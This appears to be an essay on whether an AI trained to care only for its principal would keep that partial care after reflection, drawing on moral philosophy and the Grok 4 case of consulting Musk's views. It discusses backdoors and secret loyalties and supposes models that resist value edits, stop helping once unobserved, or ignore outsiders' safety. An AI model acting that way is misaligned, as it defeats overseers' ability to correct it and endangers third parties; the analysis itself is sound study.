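# Would an AI that cares only for its principal still do so after reflection?

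## What partial care and reflective stability mean in a trained AI

Companies train AI systems to act for a person, group or organisation, called the *principal*, which is usually the system's users or the firm that pays for it. Anyone else the system's actions affect is an *outsider*. Training can leave a system with something like concern for its principal. It may or may not also produce concern for outsiders, and either concern might change if the system could examine and revise its own values.

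Suppose that organisation A trains a model to protect its staff and disregard everyone else. The model monitors the sensors in an office building where A rents the third floor and other firms rent the fourth. When the sensors detect a gas leak, the model sounds the alarm on the third floor, sends each of A's staff a safe way out, and does nothing for the fourth floor, although it could easily have sent one more message. An engineer asks why it protected the staff. It answers that they can suffer, which is also true of the people on the fourth floor.

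To *care* for someone is to give weight to their interests for their own sake, in choices as well as in words. *Partial care* gives one party's interests more weight than the equal interests of others. Most human care is partial in this sense, and A's model is an extreme case because it gives outsiders' interests no weight at all. An AI can have a principal and still care about outsiders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, uses "principals" for those whose instructions count and distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests still count. A's training instead made the model count only the interests of those whose instructions count. An agent's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests it counts for their own sake, and the moral circle of A's model includes no one beyond the third floor.

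### A habit, a goal and a stated reason

"Care" could name at least three different things in A's model, and reflection would probably do something different to each.

The model's care for A might be a habit that a cue sets off. During training, A's email addresses repeatedly appeared next to protective behaviour, and the model learned the link. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this kind of structure in backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with training data. A backdoored model learns to go from trigger to behaviour without necessarily representing anybody's interests. A loyal model has to represent who the favoured party is and what that party wants, and it has to be disposed to advance those wants in situations that nobody specified in advance. Kwon is writing about deliberately planted loyalties, but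 the contrast applies equally well to values that arise by accident.

Only the goal is care in the sense defined above. One could distinguish it from the habit by giving a fourth-floor tenant in A's building an A email address. A model with the habit would then protect the tenant and miss a new employee whose account isn't set up yet. A model with the goal would go by who works for A, whatever their email address, and might also do things no trainer showed it, such as pestering the landlord about the valve.

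Even when an AI has a goal, it can be unclear what the AI ultimately cares about. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AIs that covertly pursue goals of their own, describes a principal who cares about animal welfare. One AI shares that concern for its own sake, while another promotes animal welfare only because it wants to advance the principal's interests. If A's model resembles the second AI, outsiders may still benefit. The staff want their neighbours warned, so the model warns them, but it would stop if the staff lost interest because it doesn't care about the neighbours for their own sake. The same essay lists two forms of loyalty that don't involve weighing interests. A model might work harder, or drop its usual constraints, when it thinks a task comes from the principal. Or it might think too highly of the principal and trust their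 word too much.

The sentence "because they can suffer" may describe the model's goal, but it may also be the kind of thing the model has learned to write when asked a moral question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on the approval of human raters rewards answers that mention rights, universal principles and the prevention of harm. A model would learn to produce such answers whether or not those principles affected its behavior.

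In one experiment, 13 language models answered six classic dilemmas, to test how well their stated reasons matched their choices. Other models graded the 600 or so answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment at the bottom to universal ethical principles at the top. About 86 per cent of the models' answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. For most models, the stage of the stated reasoning matched the stage of the chosen action fairly well, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.61. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly argued from universal principles but chose what a rule-follower or a conformist would choose. The gap was smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning. These results suggest that stated reasons shouldn't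 be dismissed as noise. But the experiment can't show whether the reasons steered the choices or training shaped both separately, since either could produce an association of 0.61.

Other evidence bears more directly on whether a model can report what produced its answers. Kasat and colleagues describe work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models' written step-by-step reasoning misrepresented how they had reached their answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which answer a teenager had written, then were told the truth and had to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations and named the bias behind its mistakes most fluently. It also had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence when it judged without help.

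All of that concerns explanations given after a choice, but a reason that the model writes down beforehand can change the choice itself. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, three models changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices when the experimenters asked for a rationale first, and the direction of the change varied from model to model. The sentence about suffering that A's model writes may have had no effect on its choices at first, but it could begin to affect who gets warned if A's engineers made the model write out its reasons before each alarm.

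### When partial care has a ground

An agent can sometimes justify partial care with a *principled ground*, which is a reason for treating two parties differently that the agent can state and would accept wherever it applies. Suppose A's model had said that A hired it to look after the third floor, that the fourth floor has its own safety system, and that it would expect that system to warn the people there first. This reason can apply to anybody, and the model accepts it even when it puts A's staff second. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

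This reason justifies warning the staff first, but it doesn't justify failing to warn the fourth floor on a day when its system is down.

*Arbitrary partiality* is partial care for which the agent has no principled ground. The model's original answer would be an example if the engineer points out that the people upstairs can suffer too, and the model agrees but still warns only the third floor at the next leak. If pressed, it might say "because they work for A". That reason applies only to A's staff, so the model can accept it wherever it applies without caring about anyone else. To count as a ground, the reason would need further support, such as a contract or a promise. "Arbitrary" describes how the agent's care relates to its reasons, and is little guide to how much harm the care does. An unexplained fondness for one football club, for instance, is arbitrary but harmless.

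### Two senses of reflective stability

*Reflection* is examining one's own values and the reasons for them, with the possibility of changing them. A value has *reflective stability* if its holder would keep it after reflection, even if free to change it. People who use the phrase tend to stress one half of that definition or the other, and a value can satisfy one half without satisfying the other.

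Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it would only build a successor that thinks the same way in that regard. An AI that wants only paperclips passes this test, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. A "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan with good enough expected results, fails. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building an agent that always goes for the maximum, since that would turn out good enough too. The test depends only on what the agent would build, not on whether the value is good or whether the agent could defend it.

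The other sense is about endorsement. Anthropic hopes that Claude can reach a "reflective equilibrium" about its core values, a state in which Claude has examined them carefully and finds that it agrees with them. The phrase comes from a philosophical method of adjusting particular judgments and general principles in turn until they fit each other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this method to language models and accordingly uses "reflective stability" to mean a balance among competing considerations that justifies the values in it.

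A's model could have the first kind of stability without the second. Say the engineer explains the argument to it, and it concedes that it can find no relevant difference between the staff and the tenants. She then offers it an edit that would make it give everyone in the building equal weight. The model judges the edit as it judges everything, by what would happen to A's staff. Because the edited version would sometimes send help to the tenants first, the model rejects the edit, even though it can't defend the value it is keeping.

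A developer would like to hold at least one value in place like this on purpose. Anthropic explains to Claude why it shouldn't undermine human oversight and hopes Claude will agree, but says it doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting the explanation.

Conversely, a model can endorse a value on reflection and still give it up. Suppose a second model cares about everyone in the building and, having examined that value, stands by it. It learns that A plans to replace any model that spends time on tenants, and that the replacement would vent the gas into the fourth floor if that helped the staff. The model might accept a rewrite that makes it mildly partial to A, because it expects the tenants to fare better than they would under the replacement.

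Both senses assume that the examination takes place, but a model may go a long time without one. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's preferences as unstable if it would choose to modify them after examining them explicitly. Such an agent can behave well as long as it doesn't examine them, so A's model might protect the staff for years because of a value it would give up after a few hours of thought. In the paper's tests, preference instability increased with scale and capability, but the tests covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are too old for the results to be much evidence about current systems.

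There may also be no single value to examine. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets four structural conditions on a model's moral verdicts: they should hold up under small changes to the case, be decisive, give way when every signal favours overriding them, and respond to how much is at stake. None of the frontier models in the study met all four across its three scenarios. Scores for a single scenario ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, and the same model could be near the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another. If A's model is like this, its conclusion about the third floor may depend on which case it starts from.

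### What reflection could do to the care

Suppose A's model does examine itself, and takes seriously that its reason for protecting the staff is equally true of the tenants. It could start warning both the staff and the tenants. This is *extension*, in which reflection widens care from the principal to outsiders. Or it could decide that suffering was never its reason and that it had only learned to write the phrase, and stop warning anybody except when A's orders require it. This is *withdrawal*, in which the principal loses the model's care as well. Either change would remove the mismatch between the model's reason and its behaviour.

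The model might instead notice the mismatch, have no answer to it, and go on favouring the staff. Its partiality would then be arbitrary but would have survived examination. Or it might find that its partiality had a principled ground all along, such as the division of labour with the fourth floor's own system, and that "because they can suffer" was a poor account of that ground. The staff would then still come first, and the tenants would get whatever that ground allows them, which may be quite a lot.

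The result of reflection probably depends a good deal on what kind of care the model started with. Reflection has little to extend if the care is only a habit, but a goal that already represents why a gas leak is bad for a person has most of what it needs to cover another person. Two general pressures might also affect the result. One is toward *coherence*, which means having no conflicts among preferences that would lead the model to lose by its own standards. The other is toward *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat many of its earlier values as cases of a simpler and broader one.

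### A deployed model that consulted one person's views

A's model is hypothetical, but a model on the market has already given one person a special place in its reasoning. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, Kwon and colleagues discuss models that advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. They mention in passing that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The abstract does not name the model or the person, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their online summary of the paper, identifies them as xAI's Grok 4 and Elon Musk, who owns xAI.

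The finding dates from July 2025. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard as the first to document it. But Simon Willison, in *Grok* (11 July 2025), reports that he heard of it from Howard, who had learned of it through other users of the social network X, beginning with one who posts as micah_erfan.

Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first try. He asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, and the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When Howard asked about the same conflict, he counted 54 of 64 citations that concerned Musk's views. MacRumors adds that the news site TechCrunch got similar results on several other controversial topics. But Willison says the model "sometimes" consulted Musk's views, and he relays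 a case in which it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine", so the paper's "systematically" is a bit strong.

It is harder to say what was going on inside the model, though the three meanings of "care" help a little. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". On 15 July xAI gave a different explanation. It said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that since xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. Willison had guessed something similar, because he found no instruction about Musk in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation.

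Grok's response depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran a range of searches and returned a long comparison of both sides. It didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This looks more like a habit triggered by questions about its own opinion, or an inference from who built it, than a goal of advancing Musk's interests. None of these reports describes the model weighing what would be good for Musk. The behaviour is closest to the kind of loyalty that consists of trusting someone's word too much, which isn't partial care.

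Grok's behaviour also doesn't clearly count as a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for models that someone has intentionally made to favour a party, and it notes that xAI called Grok's behaviour unintended. The paper offers Grok as an illustration of what such favouring can look like, whether or not it is deliberate. Such favouring can plausibly arise without anyone intending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that loyalty to one's creator is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and that the people and fictional characters in its training data often show the same trait.

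xAI's remedy was a new line in the system prompt, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself. Two days earlier, as The Decoder reports, the company had also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

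## Whether consistency extends care to outsiders or withdraws it from everyone

Call one of the firms on the fourth floor B. When the engineer tells A's model that the people at B can suffer too, she is using an argument with a long history in moral philosophy. In the model's own voice, it runs:

1. I care for A's staff because they can suffer.
2. A reason applies wherever the facts it cites hold.
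3. B's staff can suffer.
4. So I have the same reason to care for B's staff.

The argument from consistency can apply to an AI that doesn't start out kind, as long as it already cares about someone for a reason. If the argument worked on every agent that could follow it, a partial AI that reasoned well would become less partial the more it thought. R. M. Hare, Thomas Nagel and Peter Singer each defended a version of the argument, and each version has a different gap.

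### Hare, Nagel and Singer

Step 2 is close to what the Oxford philosopher Hare called *universalizability*, which he thought followed from the meaning of words such as "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), the idea is that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one agent must be equally willing to make it about any other agent in a similar position. If A's model judges that it ought to warn people who are about to breathe gas, it must judge the same when the people work for B, unless it can point to a difference between the cases. Hare thought that someone who refuses to do this hasn't made a moral judgment at all.

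The rule constrains less than it seems to. On Hare's theory, we can fault a person's moral commitments only for failing to cohere with each other, not for their content. Hare's critic Bernard Williams also doubted that we could learn much about morality from the logic of "ought" and "good", since different societies may not mean the same by such words. And A's model can easily avoid the rule by saying "I protect the staff" and never "I ought to", because an agent that makes no moral judgments can't make inconsistent ones.

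Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) would rule out that escape, because its argument starts from all reasons for action, including selfish ones. Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, summarizes its central claim as the view that all reasons for action must be objective, meaning that one can state them without referring to the particular person who has them. On Nagel's view, anyone who denies this falls into a form of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only real one.

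Nagel argues roughly that a woman with a toothache, who knows she is one person among others who are equally real, should be able to describe her situation impersonally, as that of somebody who happens to be her, without leaving anything out. When she judges that she has a reason to stop her pain, she accepts a justification for acting, which can move her to act. The impersonal version of this judgment is that this person has a reason to stop this pain. If that version can't move her, it leaves something out, and she has been treating herself as real in a way that she doesn't treat others. Nothing is left out if her reason was simply that acting would stop a pain, but then it is a reason for everyone, and it applies to everyone's pain. Nagel calls the result pure altruism. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reports that he defines this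 as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's actions, simply because the interest itself gives the other a reason to act.

According to Thomas, Nicholas Sturgeon's 1974 criticism of this argument was so decisive that Nagel abandoned it. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, contends that any argument of its kind must fail, while Thomas tries to rescue it with a revised account of the impersonal standpoint. One difficulty is that someone can recognise another person's reason to act without having any reason to help. A chess spectator who takes neither side can see that Black has an excellent reason to move her queen, yet have no reason to help her. He isn't denying that she exists. A's model could likewise agree that the tenants have every reason to leave the building, and do nothing about it. Even before he abandoned the argument, Nagel claimed only that it made moral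 scepticism harder to maintain, not that it showed scepticism to be impossible.

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) begins with people who have to justify themselves to each other. Someone who takes the nuts that others have gathered, and won't let anyone take hers, has to explain the difference. "It benefits me" won't persuade the rest of the tribe. She might say that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a bigger share, but then anyone who fights as well should get the same share, and she should get less when her skill declines. So people who give reasons to a group end up giving reasons that don't favour the speaker merely for being the speaker.

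Those reasons may still favour the group. Singer quotes a biblical rule that lets Israelites buy foreigners as slaves but forbids them to treat one another as slaves. He remarks that one could recommend it disinterestedly to Israelites but hardly to Canaanites. A's model is in a similar position, because the engineer who questions it works for A. Everyone with the power to question the model can accept the answer "It keeps our people safe."

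Singer thinks reasoning tends to carry people beyond concern for their own group, like an escalator that is hard to leave halfway. A person who rejects "it benefits me" as a justification within the group, but accepts "it benefits my society" between groups, holds two conflicting rules. One of his examples is a French law that confiscated the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly abolished it in 1790. The Code Napoleon soon restored it for foreigners whose own countries didn't exempt the French, but that restriction was removed in 1819. Singer grants that growing contact between communities must also have helped widen people's concern, so the history doesn't show how much of the change was due to reasoning.

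In 1981 Singer also argued by elimination for extending equal consideration to everyone's interests. A rival principle, such as never telling a lie, either just expresses someone's preference, and so should count alongside everybody else's preferences, or claims to be a moral truth independent of all preferences, which he thought too strange to believe in. Singer withdrew this argument in an afterword to the 2011 edition. He points out that "my interests are one set among many" is a description, but "my interests are *no more important* than other people's" is a value claim. If value claims can't be true, this one can't be either, and it becomes one more preference. He also no longer thinks utilitarianism can be derived from Hare's universalizability, which he had spent years trying to do.

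Singer now sees more promise in the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that a few moral claims are true in much the same way as mathematical axioms. One of Sidgwick's axioms is that each person should regard anyone else's good as much as their own. But Singer accepts, following Derek Parfit, that people can have a reason to do something and remain entirely unmoved by it. So even if step 4 is true and A's model has a reason to care for B's staff, it doesn't follow that the model will care for them.

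### Testing the steps

The argument can also fail at step 1, which assumes that the model's stated reason is its real one. "Because they can suffer" may be a rationalization. Singer describes a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people judged a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned it and gave reasons, such as the risk of an abnormal child. When the experimenters reminded them that the story ruled those reasons out, many said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. If A's model is like that, extending its reason to the fourth floor won't change anything, because its care for the third floor never depended on that reason.

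A rationalization can later start to affect what people do, though. Singer observes that people built cars to get from place to place and then found that they liked driving for its own sake. He thinks people similarly reason impartially to justify themselves and then find that they prefer to act on the results. This depends on their disliking inconsistency, a dislike he connects with the theory of cognitive dissonance. It is uncertain whether language models have anything like this dislike. In the affordable housing experiment, writing reasons first changed models' choices, but that doesn't show that models try to make their reasons and choices consistent.

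Step 3 is hard to deny when B's staff are human beings. But Singer notes that people sometimes remove an inconsistency by adopting an otherwise implausible belief, and A's model could do the same. It might conclude that the fourth floor is probably empty at that hour, or that the gas won't rise. An engineer could check for this by seeing whether the model's estimates of who is in the building change after she asks her question.

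Step 2 claims that a reason applies wherever its facts hold, but a fact may count as a reason only if some further condition is met, which philosophers sometimes call an *enabling condition*. Suppose the model answers that suffering gives it a reason to act only when it has undertaken to look after the person. The suffering is then its reason for sounding the alarm, but wouldn't count without the undertaking. This answer is consistent as long as the model applies the condition everywhere, and so accepts that B's model may ignore A's staff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality helps to show why. It defines an impartial choice as one on which a certain sort of consideration has no influence. In its example, someone has promised an heirloom to Phil. Tossing a coin for it would be impartial, but would wrongly ignore the promise. An agent can be consistent and still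 let promises, roles and relationships count, though how much partiality they can justify is a separate question.

The reason could also refer to the agent. "They are in danger" mentions only the people in danger, whereas "they are my principal" mentions the model too. In discussing egoism, Singer says that his own ideal version would be the principle that everyone should do whatever benefits Peter Singer, and that nobody else is likely to accept it. By contrast, the principle that everyone should pursue their own interests favours no one in particular, and a person can hold it without contradiction. The corresponding principle for AIs is that each should protect its own principal, and A's model could hold it without ever warning the fourth floor. Singer objects that a group of rational beings has no reason to adopt a rule that might be disastrous for all of them. That is a good objection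 if the model cares how things go for everyone, but whether it does is the point at issue.

A reason that applies to both insiders and outsiders may have less weight for outsiders and still be enough to help them. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, quotes an appeal by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer for donations to treat trachoma, an eye infection. Most people would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and $25 can save the sight of someone in a poor country. To refuse, one would have to think that a poor child's suffering matters less than a thousandth as much as one's own child's. Similarly, if A's model would send a thousand messages to get one member of staff out of the building, and a tenant counts for a thousandth as much, it should be willing to send one message for the tenant. One message is enough to warn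 the fourth floor, so the argument can change what happens during the leak even if tenants count for far less than staff. It would help the tenants much less if both floors had to share one narrow staircase.

### Four reasons the model might give

How far the argument extends care depends on what the model puts into step 1.

Suppose the model says it cares about A's staff "because they can suffer". That reason also applies to B's staff, a courier in the lift, and any mice in the ceiling. Singer draws the boundary at sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy, because when he imagines being a tree he finds nothing to take into account. He gives equal weight only to similar interests, so he doesn't think people and mice must be treated the same, since people have plans and ideas that mice don't. The reason doesn't apply to A itself, because a company has no feelings. A model that cares on this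 basis therefore has no reason to protect A's profits or reputation except where they affect someone who has feelings.

If the model says "because they have rights", its duties depend on which rights it means. Everyone in the building has a right not to be harmed, but the model can respect that right by not pumping gas upstairs, even if it stays silent. A right to a warning would help the tenants more. Perhaps every human being has that right, or perhaps it comes from A's safety contract and doesn't extend past the third floor. In the second case, the model could recognise the rights of everyone in the building and still give the fourth floor no help. The basis of a right also affects who has it. Kantian ethics, as Schwitzgebel describes it, makes people objects of moral concern because of their rational capacities, which would include the tenants and leave out the mice.

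"Because A has done so much for me" is a reason of gratitude. It applies to anyone who has helped the model, including a technician from B who once repaired its server, but not to someone who joined A this morning and has done nothing for the model yet. A model that reasons this way can accept that B's model should favour B, so it passes Hare's test without warning anyone new. It is debatable whether A did the model a favour by building it for A's own purposes. But even if gratitude is due, it explains only why the model would do something extra for A, not why everyone else should count for nothing. A person's gratitude to a teacher likewise doesn't explain indifference to other people's teachers.

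The remaining answer, "because they are A", covers only A. It violates Sidgwick's axiom of fairness, which permits treating two cases differently only if they differ in something besides who is involved. The model can reject the axiom without contradicting itself, but it will have more trouble when A changes. Suppose B buys A and keeps only the name, or half the staff leave and start a new firm. To know whom to protect, the model has to decide whether it cared about A because of the particular people, the contract, or who paid the bills. Another party could also have a contract or pay the bills, so either of those reasons could extend to others. The model could avoid this by following the same individuals wherever they go. Its care would still be arbitrary, but it would be clear whom it was for.

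### Care that spreads without a proof

Two accounts explain how concern might widen without a four-step argument, which most people who come to care about strangers probably don't work through. Both start from care for someone in particular.

In *Morality* (1972), Williams asks what anyone could say to an amoralist, a person indifferent to moral considerations. He imagines a ruthless, rather glamorous movie gangster who cares about his mother, his child, and even his mistress. An essay in *The Point* quotes Williams as saying that "arguments of moral philosophy are not going to work" on this man, who would always rather do something else than listen.

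Still, Williams doesn't think the gangster is out of reach. When his mother is ill, he gets her a doctor because she needs one. He already acts on other people's needs, though only for a few people and only when he feels like it. He wouldn't need a new kind of thought to take a stranger's need into account, only more of the sympathy and imagination he already shows those few. *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* (Queloz, 2024) quotes Williams's complaint that sorting motives into moral and prudential leaves out "almost everything", and lists attachments to particular people among the omissions. The gangster's love for his mother is neither a duty nor a calculation. Appeals to consistency don't affect him much, partly because he never offered that love as an instance of a principle, so nobody can show him that he has applied the principle unevenly.

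The other, much older account comes from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. He advised King Xuan of Qi, who invaded a neighbouring state and killed people who had welcomed his army with food. When the king doubted that he could care for his people, Mengzi reminded him of an ox he had seen being led to ritual slaughter. The king couldn't bear its frightened look and ordered his attendants to spare it and use a sheep. His subjects thought he was being cheap, but Mengzi took the episode as proof that the king could feel compassion, and urged him to extend it from the ox to his people. Scholars disagree about whether Mengzi wanted him to extend a feeling or apply a principle of treating like cases alike. Schwitzgebel thinks it was probably both.

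Schwitzgebel calls this method "Mengzian Extension" and contrasts it with the Golden Rule. Someone who follows the Golden Rule imagines what they would want in another person's situation and concludes that they should treat that person accordingly. Someone who follows Mengzi starts with a person they already care about, sees that a more distant person is relevantly similar, and wants the same things for both. Schwitzgebel regards the Golden Rule's step from concern for oneself to concern for others as far larger than Mengzi's step from concern for someone nearby to concern for someone more distant.

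That favours Mengzi's method for A's model, which already cares about people other than itself and may not care about itself at all. The Golden Rule is also a problem for a machine. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who loves cherry pie shouldn't serve it to a guest who loathes it, so applying the rule well means imagining that you have the other person's desires. In remote cases, such as which treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, there may be no fact about what you would want. A model that imagines itself on the fourth floor has no lungs and no reason to fear gas. It could imagine being a tenant with lungs, but it would be simpler to ask what tenants need. Mengzi's method doesn't require this imagining. The model wants the staff to get out, and the tenants are like the staff in every way that matters during a gas leak, so it wants the tenants to get out too.

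Both accounts assume a good deal about the agent. Mengzi thinks that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm without having learned to, and that people can cultivate this feeling. He also assumes that someone who sees that a distant case resembles a near one can come to feel similarly about it. Williams assumes that the gangster's kindness to his mother draws on a general capacity for sympathy that he seldom uses.

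A trained model might share some of this. It learned from human writing, so it may well represent an employee in danger and a tenant in danger in nearly the same way, and if its care depends on that representation, the tenants are already close to being included. But whatever concern it has came from training, and A's training also rewarded it for knowing about the tenants and doing nothing. The gangster could simply lack practice in sympathy for strangers, while A's model has practiced ignoring them. And if its care is only a habit, seeing the likeness between the two floors won't change it. We can't determine which of these is true of a particular model from the psychology of kings and gangsters.

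### The second way to be consistent

Even if every step of the argument were sound, there would also be the problem that consistency doesn't determine whether the model should extend care to outsiders or withdraw it from everyone. Let *w*(A) be the weight the model gives to the interests of A's staff and *w*(B) the weight it gives to the equal interests of B's staff. If nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups, consistency requires that *w*(A) = *w*(B). The model meets this requirement if both weights are 1, both are 0, or both are a half. At present *w*(A) is 1 and *w*(B) is 0, so the model could become consistent by raising *w*(B) or by lowering *w*(A), and the two changes are equal in size.

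The logic also allows either outcome, because steps 2 and 3 establish only that if the suffering of A's staff gives the model a reason to care, so does the suffering of B's staff. A model that is sure it has a reason to care about A's staff will conclude that it has one to care about B's. But a model that is more confident that the suffering of B's staff gives it no reason to care than that the suffering of A's staff does can conclude that neither gives it a reason.

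Schwitzgebel mentions in a note that the Mengzi scholar Bryan Van Norden saw this difficulty. If consistency is the king's only motive, he could achieve it by caring less about the ox. Singer sees it too. He lists dropping all interest in an area as one way people remove an inconsistency there. He adds that someone can consistently make self-interest their overriding principle and use impartial talk only to impress others.

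Singer thinks few people will withdraw care from everyone, because most of us have too much natural sympathy and too many ties to our community. He adds that constant hypocrisy is uncomfortable and that people who live only for their own pleasure tend to get bored of it. These reasons are plausible for humans, but they offer little reassurance about A's model, which has no friends to deceive and may never get bored.

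If the model's care is real, there is a better reason to expect extension. The model would judge any change to its values by what would happen to A's staff, as it judged the engineer's edit. Warning the tenants takes one message, while ceasing to care about the staff could get them killed. The model may refuse both changes, as it refused the edit, but if it must choose one, its care for the staff would lead it to choose extension. Withdrawal becomes likely only if that care has already stopped guiding the decision, which could happen in a few ways.

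### What could make an agent stop caring

The model might come to think, "I care about the staff only because A trained me to." This is a *debunking argument*, which explains where a belief or value came from in order to weaken its hold. Singer himself uses one when he discusses the psychologist Joshua Greene's work on two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people would throw a switch that diverts it towards one person, but wouldn't push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's brain scans linked the second judgment to emotional responses, and Singer suggests that these evolved in small groups where all violence was at close quarters. He argues that if this explains the difference between the two judgments, we should doubt that the difference matters morally. He acknowledges that critics have questioned the results, and that brain data alone can't show that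 a moral view is right or wrong.

An agent that applies this kind of argument to all its values can't use it to choose among them. Singer says that if biology or culture explained all our moral beliefs equally well, the explanation couldn't count against any particular one, since we would still have to decide what to do. Training produced the model's care for the staff, but it also produced the model's taste for consistency and any wish it has to discard values it can't justify. If coming from training discredits the care, it also discredits the motive for giving it up.

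A more selective debunking argument would probably favour the tenants. A trained its model to protect the staff partly because gas injures people, and the model could still cite that harm as a reason today. But A trained it to disregard the fourth floor because B wasn't paying for the system, and the only fact about the tenants in that explanation is whose budget they fall under. Singer likewise uses debunking to reject narrow loyalties while keeping impartial concern. He concedes that this works only if ethics has a rational part that debunking doesn't undermine, and since 2011 he has based that claim on the existence of objective moral truths. A model that doubts there are any such truths could debunk both the boundary and the care.

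The model wouldn't have to stop caring even then. Parents who learn that evolution explains their love for their children generally go on loving them, because the love never depended on a theory of its origin. The model's care would be vulnerable if it depended on such a belief, for instance if the model protected the staff only because it thought it had discovered that they deserved protection.

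The model might instead discover that what looked like care was a means to something else. For example, it might find that it protected the staff because doing so earned approval during training, and approval was what it wanted. Once nobody is grading it, it has no reason to sound the alarm. Strictly, the model has not withdrawn its care, because it never cared about the staff, but the people on the third floor lose its protection either way.

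But an agent that began doing something for a reward may no longer be doing it for that reward, as Singer's example of driving for pleasure illustrates. Schwitzgebel describes a similar way people may come to care, which he calls learning by doing. Someone drawn into helping others may find the help worthwhile, or may simply form the habit. The model should therefore ask what it would do now if the approval stopped, not how its concern started. If it would still warn the staff when no one would ever know, approval isn't its only reason for doing so.

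In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams claims that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, a loss that could happen even to an agent whose care was real. Part of his case rests on thick concepts, such as brutality, cowardice and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate an action. People who live with the concept of brutality can know that an act was brutal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they lose that knowledge if they lose the concept and the way of life that supports it. If a model protected A out of loyalty and then reasoned its way out of thinking in terms of loyalty, it would no longer have the thought that led it to protect A.

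In *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Smyth describes how reflection can undermine a single loyalty. He suggests that a person who steps back from a loyalty in effect tries to justify it to an imagined critic who shares some of their other values but lacks the loyalty. The shared history and affection that make a friend seem worth it mean nothing to this critic, so the person has to give another reason, for example that loyal people are happier or more useful. That may be true, but if the person comes to be loyal because it is useful, they will stop being loyal as soon as it isn't.

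Smyth borrows an example from the philosopher Edward Craig. Some frightened people set up a king to keep them safe. A rebellion breaks out, and the king orders them to fight. If they obey him only for the sake of their safety, they do best to walk off the battlefield, and then the king can't keep anyone safe. The arrangement works only if the subjects' loyalty doesn't depend on their safety. The care that A's model has could fail in the same way. If a critic who doesn't share that care presses the model to justify it, the model might say that caring for the staff makes it a better safety system, but that reason no longer applies on a night when A has already decided to replace the model.

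Smyth stresses that looking at a commitment from outside is an ordinary part of ethical life, and that it causes trouble only when the outside justification supports something different from the commitment. He thinks no reflective being can avoid such conflicts altogether, but people often keep their commitments despite them. His example is a book chapter in which Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend a form of utilitarianism that only an elite should believe, while admitting that, by that theory's standards, they arguably shouldn't have written the chapter. They published it anyway, and Smyth suspects they did so out of love for philosophy.

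In his account, the imagined critic also keeps some of the agent's other values, and the outcome depends largely on which ones. Suppose the model cares about A's staff because they can suffer, and has even a little concern for suffering elsewhere. It can then justify its care for the staff to the critic, who shares that concern, without an argument about usefulness. A model that cares about A's staff and nobody else has no such concern to appeal to once it sets that care aside. The training that kept it from caring about the tenants would then also have left the staff less secure.

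## Whether care for one party alone can survive reflection

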